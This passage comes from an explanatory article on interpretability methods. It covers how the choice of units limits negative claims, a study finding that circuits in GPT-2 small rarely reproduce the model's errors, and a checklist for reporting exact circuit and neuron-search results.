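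The choice of units also limits negative claims. Suppose 100 independent neurons each have variance 1 and the property is their sum divided by 10. An exact solver would prove that no five neurons explain more than 5% of the property's variance. Yet a single direction in activation space, which a sparse autoencoder might learn as one feature, explains all of it. A researcher could correctly claim that no five neurons encode this property, but would be wrong to conclude that the model has no simple representation of it. Running the same exact search on neurons and on learned features would at least show how much the answer depends on the units.

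### Does a faithful circuit explain the model's mistakes?

A circuit can score well on all the measures of faithfulness so far by being right whenever the model is right. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) tested what circuits do when the model is wrong. On indirect object identification, GPT-2 small chose the wrong name in 884 of 100,000 prompts. A circuit that always chose the right name would therefore agree with the model on more than 99% of prompts but explain none of its errors.

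Real circuits came close to this. With mean patching, a hand-built circuit from earlier research and three kinds of automatically discovered circuit matched the model's answer on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts the model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The hand-built circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 and reproduced 15% of the errors. The difference may be partly because errors tend to be close calls, which a small disturbance can reverse. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that were equally close, some gaps on other tasks shrank, but the gaps on this task remained. The problem isn't universal, since one circuit for completing Python documentation reproduced errors slightly better than correct answers.

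Zhang and colleagues then looked for the parts missing from the hand-built circuit. Adding 63 attention-head outputs at particular token positions raised the share of errors the circuit reproduced from 14% to 75% on new prompts, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.4 points. Comparable random additions reached a median of 29%. Some of the added heads pass on information about the object in the sentence. When they replaced that information with information about a snack, the extended circuit switched back to the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts whose errors it had newly reproduced.

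A search for the smallest circuit that gets the task right tends to leave out heads that contribute to the model's errors, since they don't help with the right answer. A proof that the circuit is minimal would make the omission look justified. Researchers can address this by including the errors in the optimization problem, for example by requiring the circuit to match the model on 95% of its correct answers and, separately, on 75% of its errors.

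When Zhang and colleagues gave errors half of the weight in a greedy search, agreement on errors rose from 9% to 37% and agreement on correct answers fell from 99% to 91%. The search may have missed a better circuit. An exact method could determine whether a circuit of the same size can do well on both, if someone found a way to compute the bounds it needs.

### What to report

A report of an exact result should give readers enough detail to restate the problem that the solver solved:

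- **Objective:** the loss, the ridge weight and the scaling of the activations. For a circuit, this means the faithfulness threshold, the patching rule, and whether the test keeps only the selected edges.
- **Data:** the source and number of examples, and for circuits the number of prompts that the model gets right and wrong, with the circuit's agreement on each group.
- **Pool:** the number of candidates, the filter that produced them, and any bound that covers the components it removed.
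- **Outcome:** whether the solver finished, its numerical tolerance or remaining gap, and any assumption behind the proof, such as monotonicity.
- **Alternatives:** the number of subsets within a stated tolerance of the best, the components they share, and the result of a good heuristic on the same problem.
- **Further tests:** performance on new examples, the number of candidates compared on them, and the effect of intervening on the chosen components.

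In an invented example, a researcher who searched a layer of 2,048 neurons might report: "On 10,000 passages, with hinge loss and a ridge weight of 0.001 on activations of unit variance, no three neurons in the layer bring the objective below 0.30. Twelve triples come within 5% of that value, and all include neuron 7. The best triple classifies 91% of 5,000 new passages correctly, give or take 1.9 points, and greedy search finds the same triple. Replacing the triple's activations with values from other passages raises the model's loss on French text by 6%."
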